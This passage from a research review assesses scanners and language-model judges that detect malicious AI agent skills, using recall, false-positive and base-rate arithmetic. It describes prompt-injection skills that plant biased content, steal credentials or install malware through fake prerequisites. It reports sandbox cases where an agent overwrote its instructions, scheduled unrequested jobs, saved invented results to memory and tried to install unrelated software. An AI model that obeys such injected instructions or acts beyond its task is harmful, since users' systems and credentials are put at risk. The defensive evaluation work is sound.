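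Guo and colleagues kept a prompt injection only if the agent obeyed it or noticed and refused it. This probably removed some of the subtlest injections and made the test easier. Two researchers reviewed all 703 collected skills and a sample of 300 generated ones, and they agreed with every label in the sample. The evidence for these labels is much stronger than the evidence for SkillVetBench's.

The benign labels are weaker. The 4,000 skills are among ClawHub's most downloaded and had passed its security screening, but Guo and colleagues don't describe reviewing them by hand. If that screening included VirusTotal, it had already removed skills that VirusTotal would flag, which would partly explain why VirusTotal raised only four false alarms.

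They tested 12 scanner configurations. Three used a general language model to judge the skill: Sentry's scanner in its full mode with Claude Haiku 4.5, and Cisco's skill-scanner and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, both with GPT-5.4-mini. Guo and colleagues also class LLM Guard as based on a language model, but it needed no choice of chat model and is probably a specialised classifier. Here are the three judges and five of the rule-based or signature-based configurations. The last column applies their error rates to the marketplace with 50 malicious skills in 10,000:

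| Scanner | Model judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 50 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | Yes | 98.4% | 23.4% | 80.5% | 2.1% |
| Cisco, with model | Yes | 92.7% | 36.6% | 71.4% | 1.3% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Yes | 86.6% | 15.5% | 84.6% | 2.7% |
| SkillScan-Security | No | 84.0% | 63.6% | 56.6% | 0.7% |
| Cisco, rules only | No | 35.6% | 9.6% | 78.5% | 1.8% |
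| Sentry, rules only | No | 28.7% | 13.7% | 67.3% | 1.0% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | No | 28.7% | 2.1% | 93.2% | 6.6% |
| VirusTotal | No | 21.6% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 52% |

The Sentry and Cisco scanners give the best evidence that model judges help, because Guo and colleagues ran each with and without a model. The gap between a scanner's recall and its false-positive rate measures how well it separates harmful skills from harmless ones, since flagging skills at random would make the two rates equal. Adding the model widened that gap from 15 to 75 percentage points for Sentry and from 26 to 56 for Cisco.

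The judges also flagged between one in six and more than one in three popular, presumably harmless skills. Guo and colleagues explain that harmless skills also install helper programs, run shell commands and ask for access tokens. At these rates, a marketplace couldn't remove every flagged skill automatically, but it could use the flags to choose which skills to examine further. False-positive rates may be lower for simpler skills than for the popular ones in this test.

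F1 can hide a high false-positive rate. In a separate comparison, Guo and colleagues ran Attention Tracker, a defence against prompt injection, on the same skills. It flagged all 7,944, including the harmless ones, and still had an F1 of 66.4%, higher than eight of the nine configurations that didn't use a general language model as judge.

### Attacks in instructions and attacks in the wild

The abstract of *MalSkillBench* presents the 98.4% recall as a result for code injection and describes a collapse on prompt injection. The detailed results don't support this for Sentry, which caught 99.8% of code injections and 97.6% of prompt injections. Its 98.4% recall is for all malicious skills together.

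The other two judges had more trouble with instructions than with code. AI-Infra-Guard's recall fell from 99.2% on code injection to 74.8% on prompt injection, and Cisco's fell from 96.5% to 83.1%. Both did worst on skills that insert false or biased content into an agent's answers, catching 35.8% and 32.1% of them. These skills are hard to recognise because harmless skills also tell the agent what its answers should contain, so a judge has to decide whether the instructions serve the skill's stated purpose.

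GPT-5.4-mini helped label the prompt injections, and the two weaker judges also used it. If it missed the same injections in both roles, the test would overstate those judges' recall. Sentry used a different model and still did better, but it also had different instructions, so the result doesn't show which model is the better judge.

When Guo and colleagues looked only at the 703 skills collected from public sources, VirusTotal's recall rose from 21.6% to 87.9% and Snyk's from 28.7% to 77.2%, while AI-Infra-Guard's fell from 86.6% to 74.0%. Most of the collected skills use the same trick as the ClawHavoc campaign, a fake prerequisite that installs malware, and two accounts published 81% of them. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that deliver malware but only 3 of the 33 that steal credentials.

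Guo and colleagues write that this change moves VirusTotal from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. But their figures for individual behaviours imply that Sentry's full mode caught at least 92% of the collected skills, so VirusTotal was third at best. Still, anyone who tested scanners only on known marketplace malware would greatly overestimate how well VirusTotal detects other attacks.

These results also cast doubt on SkillVetBench's labels. Hossain and colleagues say their malicious skills include samples from ClawHavoc, but VirusTotal flagged only 15 of the 78. Probably few of the 78 contain the kind of malware that VirusTotal detects so reliably in the larger test, though its engines may also have become better at detecting it between the two studies.

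### Detectors that meet an unfamiliar source

In *MalSkillBench*, most malicious skills came from a generator and the benign ones came from ClawHub. A detector trained on such data could learn to recognise the generator's writing style instead of the harm. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem by combining 13 public sources, including *MalSkillBench*.

Wang and colleagues first removed copies, which make a test look larger than it is. Counting skills that differed only in formatting as copies reduced the 3,944 malicious skills from *MalSkillBench* to 3,430. They also excluded 34 texts that one source labelled malicious and another benign. The final set has 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. They left out the 4,000 benign skills from *MalSkillBench* because the evidence that those skills were harmless was only a clean scan. Some "false alarms"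 on those skills could therefore be correct.

Wang and colleagues' best detector was a linear classifier. It gives each word a weight based on the training skills, adds up the weights of the words in a new skill, and flags the skill if the total is high enough. When they split the skills at random into training and test sets, it flagged 9.4% of the benign ones. When they tested it on three sources absent from its training data, it still caught 802 of 839 malicious skills (95.6%), but it flagged 340 of 545 benign ones (62.4%), apparently because it had learned to classify unfamiliar writing as malicious.

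They also ran three existing scanners on these unfamiliar sources. Cisco's scanner caught 2.5% of the malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of the benign ones. SkillFortify did worse than chance, catching 25.3% of the malicious skills and flagging 49.9% of the benign ones. SkillSpector caught none and flagged 0.6%. All three received only each skill's main instruction text, so they could not find harmful code in separate scripts.

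None of these results measure how well a language model judges tools, so the 62.4% is not an estimate of how often such a judge raises false alarms. The three trained detectors count words or character sequences. Wang and colleagues don't describe any of the scanners as using a language model, and they ran SkillSpector with its model switched off.

A model judge has less opportunity to make the same mistake, because nobody trains it on the labelled skills. But its designers can still adjust the prompt, the examples or the cut-off until they suit one source. To detect this, they would have to choose the settings using some sources and report results on others. SkillVetBench's labelled skills all come from ClawHub, so its test can't show how well the judge would do on skills from other sources.

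### Why a flag rate is not a share of malicious skills

Holzbauer and colleagues reported that scanners flagged 46.8% of ClawHub's skills. They examined 238,180 skills to see how many still looked dangerous in the context of their repositories (the online project folders the skills come from), and only 0.52% remained flagged.

The extra context helps because a SKILL.md file often doesn't contain enough information to explain its instructions. For example, an instruction to download a program and give it an access token looks alarming in isolation. If the repository belongs to the company that issues the token and contains the program's source code, the instruction is probably ordinary setup.

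The drop from 46.8% to 0.52% suggests that most of the original flags were not evidence of malice, but it doesn't measure how many were false. The higher figure is for one marketplace, so the two percentages may not describe the same set of skills. The lower figure also counts flagged skills, not skills confirmed to be harmful. An attacker can copy an honest project or take over an abandoned one, and the repository would then make a harmful skill look safer.

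A flag rate mixes correct flags with false alarms. If p is the share of harmful skills, then

flag rate = recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p),

where specificity is the share of harmless skills that the scanner leaves alone, or 1 minus the false-positive rate. Solving for p gives

p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

Suppose a scanner with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 85% flags 17% of a marketplace. The estimated share of harmful skills is

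(0.17 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.75 ≈ 2.7%.

About six in seven flags are wrong or refer to something other than the harm in question. The estimated share of harmful skills is very sensitive to the specificity, falling to zero at 83% and rising to 5.2% at 87%. When harmful skills are rare, even a small error in the specificity can be larger than the share being estimated. A negative estimate means that at least one of the three inputs is wrong for that marketplace.

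SkillVetBench's default judge flagged 30.5% of the 979 marketplace skills it scored. On the labelled test, its recall was 100% and the Wilson interval for its specificity was 85% to 100%. If those rates held for the marketplace skills, between 18% and 30.5% of them would be harmful. Even the low end is above the roughly 12% that Koi's first audit of ClawHub found malicious, and other audits found fewer.

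One explanation is that the judge flags exploitable skills as well as malicious ones. Another is that the labelled test's specificity doesn't carry over to the marketplace. The test's 22 benign skills were unusually simple, and it probably used a larger judge than the leaderboard's default. A marketplace can get a better estimate by having people review a random sample of its own skills, both flagged and unflagged. Reviewing only the flagged ones would measure precision but miss the harmful skills that the scanner passed.

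### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Hossain and colleagues have not yet checked whether the stated confidence of SkillVetBench's judge matches its accuracy. The tests by Guo and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues don't show whether other scanners' stated confidence matches their accuracy, because both groups report results for verdicts and not for confidence.

The usual way to check a judge's stated confidence is to group its verdicts by confidence and calculate the share of each group that is correct. If a judge gives 200 verdicts with a confidence of about 0.9 and 150 of them are correct, its accuracy in that group is 75% and it is overconfident by about 15 percentage points. A reliability diagram plots this comparison for every group.

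Hossain and colleagues propose to correct the confidence values later, using their 100 labelled skills and a method such as temperature scaling. Temperature scaling moves all the values towards or away from certainty by a common factor, chosen to fit the judge's record of right and wrong answers. The judge reportedly made no mistakes on the labelled skills, so the best fit would push its confidence in every verdict towards 1.

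High confidence can also result from how researchers select their data. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5.4-mini's confidence was above 0.7 for 99.7% of the prompt injections they accepted, which they take as a sign that the attacks were not borderline. But they accepted an injection only if it left matching keywords in the agent's output or the model's confidence was at least 0.7. The reviewers' agreement with the sampled labels is better evidence, although it covers only attacks that passed this filter.

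A judge's confidence can be accurate on a test set but far too high in a marketplace where malicious skills are rarer. Suppose that 90% of the "malicious" verdicts a judge gives with a confidence of 0.9 are correct on a set like SkillVetBench's, where 78% of the skills are malicious. The odds that such a verdict is correct are 9 to 1, but the odds that any skill in the set is malicious are already 78 to 22, or about 3.5 to 1, so the verdict raises the odds by a factor of only about 2.5. In the marketplace with 50 malicious skills in 10,000, the starting odds are 50 to 9,950. If the verdict raises them by the same factor, the chance that the skill is malicious is about 1.3%, although the judge would still report a confidence of 0.9.

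## Combining judges with other scanners, sandbox tests and human review

When malicious skills are rare, most of a judge's flags are false alarms, so a marketplace needs more evidence before it removes a flagged skill. It can run other scanners, have several judges vote, test the skill in a sandbox (an isolated environment where it can't do real damage), or ask a person to review it.

Some marketplaces already use several scanners. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) lists three for ClawHub: the marketplace's own fixed rules, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard. It also lists three for skills.sh, and none for skillsmp.com or skills.rest.

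### How often ClawHub's scanners agree

Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal, static code checks and SkillSpector on ClawHub's 67,453 skills in May 2026. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, or 52.8%. Of these, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner. All three flagged 468, or 0.69% of the total. Agreement between each pair of scanners was only slightly better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.045 and 0.082.

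Koc and colleagues had expected the scanners' results to overlap much more. They conclude that the scanners check for different things: VirusTotal looks for known malware in the files, static analysis looks for risky patterns, and SkillSpector assesses what the instructions let an agent do. If so, the disagreement is useful, and a marketplace that relied on one scanner would miss everything that scanner misses.

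But much of the disagreement comes from how often SkillSpector flags. It flagged 48.7% of all skills, while VirusTotal flagged 7.7% and static analysis 6.6%. If all three had flagged skills at random at those rates, 87.5% of the flagged skills would have had only one flag, and 0.25% of all skills would have had three. The scanners therefore overlap more than chance would predict. The share of flags with support from another scanner also varies greatly:

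| Scanner | Skills flagged | Share that another scanner also flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 65% |
| Static analysis | 4,434 | 82% |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 19% |

SkillSpector flagged 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged. Its high flag rate also limits kappa. Even if it had flagged every skill that VirusTotal flagged, kappa for that pair would have been only 0.16. VirusTotal and static analysis have similar flag rates, so their kappa could have reached 0.91, but it was 0.054. Their low agreement is the best evidence that two of the scanners detect different things.

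Agreement also depends on what counts as a flag. Koc and colleagues counted every SkillSpector result marked suspicious or malicious, while *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* counts only a recommendation not to install. In the version of SkillSpector that NVIDIA documented in May, that recommendation required a score above 50. Skills with a clean verdict on ClawHub scored 22.1 on average, so the stricter definition would probably remove many of the flags raised by only one scanner.

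### Do the scanners specialise?

Koc and colleagues compare the scanners' flags with ClawScan's final verdicts to show that the scanners specialise. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills with a malicious verdict and 12.7% of those with a suspicious one. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the suspicious skills and all 14 of the malicious skills for which it had a result. The reported figure for malicious skills is only 6.8%, which makes SkillSpector look like the opposite of VirusTotal, because it counts the 192 malicious skills without a SkillSpector result as negative.

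The VirusTotal figures don't have this problem, but they are circular. ClawScan's model receives the three scanners' results before it gives a verdict. A VirusTotal detection may be the reason the model called a skill malicious, in which case the 72.8% partly measures how much the model relies on VirusTotal. The same applies to SkillSpector's 75.3%.

SkillSpector and ClawScan both use language models, so Koc and colleagues prefer to study disagreement, which a shared method can't inflate. This is a good defence of the kappa values, which don't involve the verdict, but not of the comparison with ClawScan.

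Two further tests would be more informative. ClawHub could rerun ClawScan with one scanner's results hidden and count how many verdicts change. Researchers could also check whether VirusTotal's flags are concentrated among the 6,785 skills that include code, as they should be if it mainly detects malware in bundled programs. Koc and colleagues released the data needed for the second test but don't report the result.

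### Votes among several judges

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%.

Nine such judges would reach 98%. But real judges share some of their mistakes. Suppose every judge gets the same 10% of skills wrong, perhaps because the documentation is misleading, and makes its other mistakes independently. If each judge is still right 80% of the time overall, three of them reach only 86.9%, and adding more judges cannot raise accuracy above 90%.

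*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much independent information a panel provides. Its nine judges were worth only about 2.2 independent votes, and adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference. The standard formula for n equally correlated judges gives

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of about 0.39 would reduce nine judges to 2.2 votes and five judges to 2.0. The study also found that giving some judges more weight than others couldn't recover the missing information, and that a unanimous vote was much weaker evidence than it appeared.

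These results don't come from scoring agent skills, and there seems to be no published test of majority voting on that task. The closest evidence comes from the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, which includes SkillSieve, a system in which several models debate high-risk skills. SkillSieve caught 56 of 69 malicious skills with one false alarm, while a single model given a few examples caught 52 with two false alarms. SkillSieve also filters the skills first and splits the analysis into smaller tasks, so the improvement may not come from the debate.

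A marketplace can check whether a second judge is worth adding by counting how often both judges are wrong about the same labelled skill. If each is wrong about 20% of skills and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 4%. If both are wrong about 12%, the second judge adds much less. A judge with different weaknesses would probably help more than several similar ones.

### Adding other kinds of scanner

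Guo and colleagues tested combinations of scanners on their 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. They first paired scanners for malicious software packages with defences against prompt injection, hoping that one would cover the code and the other the instructions. When a flag from either tool was enough to count a skill as malicious, several pairs caught every malicious skill but also flagged nearly all the benign ones. When both tools had to flag a skill, the pairs with almost no false alarms caught at most 5% of the malicious skills.

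They also added one tool of each kind to a judge designed for skills. With AI-Infra-Guard as the judge, they kept its flags only if at least one of the other two tools agreed. Recall fell from 86.6% to 86.2%, and F1, which combines recall and precision, rose from 85.6% to 85.9%. That works out to about 50 fewer false alarms, out of 620, and about 17 more missed malicious skills. Requiring all three tools to agree cut the false-positive rate to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but recall dropped to about 36%. These are the best results among the pairs they tried, so a marketplace that chose its tools in advance would probably do slightly worse.

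Guo and colleagues conclude that combining verdicts can't replace reading the code and instructions together. In their example, a skill installs a helper program. The installation may be harmless or malicious, depending on whether the skill's stated task needs the program. A tool that reads only the code or only the instructions can't distinguish these cases.

This argument is weaker against combining two judges that both read the whole skill, a combination Guo and colleagues don't report. Sentry's scanner in full mode missed 64 malicious skills and AI-Infra-Guard missed 527, so both must have flagged the same 3,353 or more, at least 85% of the malicious skills. Requiring both to agree would lower recall by at most 1.6 percentage points compared with AI-Infra-Guard alone. About 145 false alarms would remain if the two judges' false alarms were independent, but up to 620 could remain if the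 judges tend to flag the same harmless skills. The published benchmark results should be enough to calculate the actual number.

### Confirmation in a sandbox

SkillVetBench's second stage runs only the skills that the judge rated suspicious or malicious and that VirusTotal or ClawScan also flagged. Hossain and colleagues install each skill in an isolated copy of OpenClaw, where GPT-3.5-turbo acts as the agent. They give the agent ordinary requests that use the skill's advertised functions, then hostile requests meant to provoke harm. The sandbox logs tool calls, network activity, file operations, commands the agent runs and credential access. They reclassify a suspicious skill as malicious only if the log shows harmful behaviour that they can attribute to the skill.

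The entry requirement excludes many of the skills that most need testing. In the verdicts Hossain and colleagues report, VirusTotal and ClawScan together flagged at most 44 of the 78 malicious skills, and only 3 of the 19 with prompt injection. For the rest, there is only the judge's opinion, which the second stage can't confirm or refute.

Only 6 of the 78 skills moved up to malicious, but the other 72 didn't necessarily pass a test. At least 34 of them didn't meet the entry requirement, and Hossain and colleagues print test requests for only seven skills.

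The logs also don't always show that the skill caused the harm. In the most serious case, testers sent a malicious request to an agent using xiaohongshu_mcp. Within 23 seconds, the agent had overwritten the skill's instructions, scheduled ten recurring jobs and saved invented benchmark results to its memory. This shows that someone can misuse the agent while it has this skill, not that the skill's author intended harm. In another case, the agent confused the marketplace's name with that of an unrelated software package and installed the package. A newer model might not make that mistake.

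A control run would help separate these causes. The testers could give the same agent the same hostile requests without the skill, or with a harmless skill that has the same permissions. If the agent still did the same damage, the skill probably wasn't the cause. Hossain and colleagues don't describe such a control.

Their case study of a skill called update is more convincing because the request was harmless. They asked an agent running Claude Sonnet to check whether any skills needed updating. It made at least 22 tool calls over about half an hour and tried to install a trading program unrelated to the task. The installation failed only because it required an administrator password. VirusTotal and ClawHub's scanner had already flagged this skill, so the sandbox test strengthened an existing suspicion.

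### What an unconfirmed suspicion means

A sandbox can fail to trigger real malware because the skill may act only on a certain date, look for a particular file, or need an account that the test agent doesn't have. Guo and colleagues designed the attacks in their benchmark themselves, knew what behaviour to look for and could revise a failed attack up to three times, yet they confirmed only 75.8% of prompt injections, compared with 94.5% of code injections. For prompt injections hidden in places such as comments or invisible characters, the rate was 62.5%.

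Some of those failures were attacks that didn't work, so the sandbox would probably confirm a larger share of working attacks. But a marketplace has a harder task, because it doesn't know which request will trigger a skill or what harm to expect.

How much a clean run should reduce suspicion depends on how often the sandbox triggers real attacks. Suppose a flagged skill has a 30% chance of being malicious, and harmless skills never fail the test. If the sandbox triggers 75% of malicious skills, the chance that the skill is malicious after a clean run is

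(0.30 × 0.25) / (0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70) ≈ 10%.

If the sandbox triggers harmful behavior in only 20% of malicious skills, a skill that shows no harm there still has about a 26% chance of being malicious. For a skill that never entered the sandbox, the chance stays at 30%. A marketplace should therefore distinguish between "not tested" and "tested, no harm seen", which SkillVetBench's "suspicious" verdict combines.

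Koc and colleagues consider behavioural testing the most accurate signal but hard to do for a whole marketplace. Computing time may not be the main obstacle. Guo and colleagues limited each run to six minutes. With that limit, running each of ClawHub's 67,453 skills once would take at most 6,745 hours, or under three days on 100 machines. The agent's model would add to the cost, and somebody would still have to supply realistic requests, test accounts and a way to interpret the logs.

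### Which skills people should review

Human reviewers can judge whether a skill's permissions suit its purpose, but they can't read everything. Koc and colleagues suggest concentrating on hard cases, such as skills that only one scanner flagged, skills with conflicting results, and clean skills with a SkillSpector advisory. They also suggest including more skills from high-risk categories and more that contain code.

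This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but the sample would contain too many disputed skills to represent the marketplace. The results need weighting by the size of each group. Here are the group sizes on ClawHub, with invented results for 100 reviewed skills from each:

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills on ClawHub | Harmful among 100 reviewed | Estimated harmful skills |
|---|---|---|---|
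| None | 31,853 | 1 | 319 |
| One | 29,153 | 5 | 1,458 |
| Two | 5,979 | 20 | 1,196 |
| Three | 468 | 50 | 234 |

In the combined sample, 19% of skills are harmful, but the weighted estimate for the whole marketplace is 4.8%.

The list of hard cases leaves out most skills that no scanner flagged, which are the ones that show what the scanners miss. This group also needs a larger sample. If a sample of 100 contains one harmful skill, the 95% interval for the share of harmful skills in the group runs from about 0.2% to 5.4%, or roughly 60 to 1,700 skills. The share of harmful skills that at least one scanner catches could then be anywhere from 62% to 98%, even if the other three estimates were exact.

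Koc and colleagues propose that reviewers record details such as the declared purpose, permissions, outside destinations for data, and handling of secrets, and derive the verdict from those. To test a SARS judge, reviewers could score each of the five SARS criteria without seeing the model's levels. If they agreed with the judge on irreversibility but not on blast radius, the marketplace would know which part of the rubric to fix. Comparing only the final verdicts could miss the problem, because two wrong levels can cancel out in the total.

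Reviewers also disagree, and Koc and colleagues propose reporting that disagreement as a separate result. If two experts assign the same blast radius to only 60% of skills, the level description probably needs rewriting, and a judge that matches one of them 60% of the time isn't necessarily worse than a person. Readers can't see this disagreement if reviewers discuss each case and publish only the agreed answer. Guo and colleagues settled disputes this way for the skills they collected from public sources, and they don't report how often the two reviewers initially differed.

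The same reviewers also agreed completely on 300 generated skills, but this doesn't show how well people recognise malicious skills. Every skill in the sample had already passed the benchmark's automated test for malice, and the reviewers could see the evidence from that test. Reviewers who answered "malicious" every time would also have agreed on all 300. Kappa is undefined when every answer is the same, because the agreement expected by chance is also 100%.

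OpenClaw announced version 1 of the ClawHub dataset with only automated labels. Koc and colleagues write that they withheld human labels confirming some of its skills as malicious so they could publish sooner. They mention plans for a human-annotated subset in one passage, but in another call it "a direction rather than a commitment". Copies of the dataset from June 2026 contain only version 1, and it is unclear whether the subset has appeared since.

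### How much power to give the model

A marketplace that combines fixed rules with a model has to decide what happens when they disagree. It can let the model raise a rule's result but never lower it, let the model change the result in either direction, or use the model's score only to decide which skills people review first.

Suppose that 50 of 10,000 skills are malicious. The fixed rules catch 30% of the malicious skills and flag 10% of the harmless ones, while the model catches 90% and flags 15%. These figures are invented but close to some that Guo and colleagues measured. If the rules and the model make their errors independently, and a person spends ten minutes on each flagged skill, the results are:

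| Decision rule | Malicious skills caught | False alarms | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules alone | 15 | 995 | 168 |
| Model may only raise | 47 | 2,338 | 397 |
| Model may raise or lower | 45 | 1,493 | 256 |

Letting the model lower results saves 141 hours of review and misses only about two more malicious skills. This looks worthwhile unless skill authors learn to fool the model. If they succeed completely, the marketplace still catches the 15 malicious skills that the rules find if the model can only raise results, but catches none if it can also lower them. A compromise is to let the model dismiss warnings about a skill's capabilities but not a match with known malware.

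ClawScan's model often changes the results of other scanners, in both directions. It gave a clean verdict to 1,847 (35%) of the 5,225 skills that VirusTotal flagged, and it rated 5,333 skills suspicious and 50 malicious that no scanner had flagged. Without human labels, Koc and colleagues can't say how many of these decisions were correct. Reviewing all 1,847 cleared skills would take about 308 hours at ten minutes each, but even a sample of 200 would show whether the model dismisses VirusTotal's warnings too easily.

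Using the model only to order the queue suits a marketplace with limited staff. In the example above, reviewers can check 600 skills in 100 hours. Reviewing a random 600 would find about 3 of the 50 malicious skills, while reviewing a random 600 of those the model flagged would find about 18. Starting with the highest scores would find more if higher scores indicate greater risk. However, a malicious skill near the bottom of the queue may never reach a reviewer, so the model can still let it through in practice. Reserving some hours for randomly chosen low-scoring skills would show how often this happens.

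The marketplace also has to decide when to block a skill without waiting for a person. If R is the cost of letting a malicious skill through divided by the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless one, blocking is worthwhile when the chance that the skill is malicious is above

1 / (1 + R).

If 50 of 10,000 skills are malicious, the error rates that Guo and colleagues measured imply that about 2.1% of flags from Sentry's full mode would be correct, compared with about 52% of VirusTotal's. Blocking a skill on a Sentry flag therefore makes sense only if R, the harm of admitting a malicious skill divided by the harm of blocking a safe one, is above about 47. For VirusTotal, R needs to be only about 1. A marketplace could reasonably block skills automatically after a VirusTotal match and send flags from Sentry's judge to reviewers, who would spend ten minutes on each false alarm.
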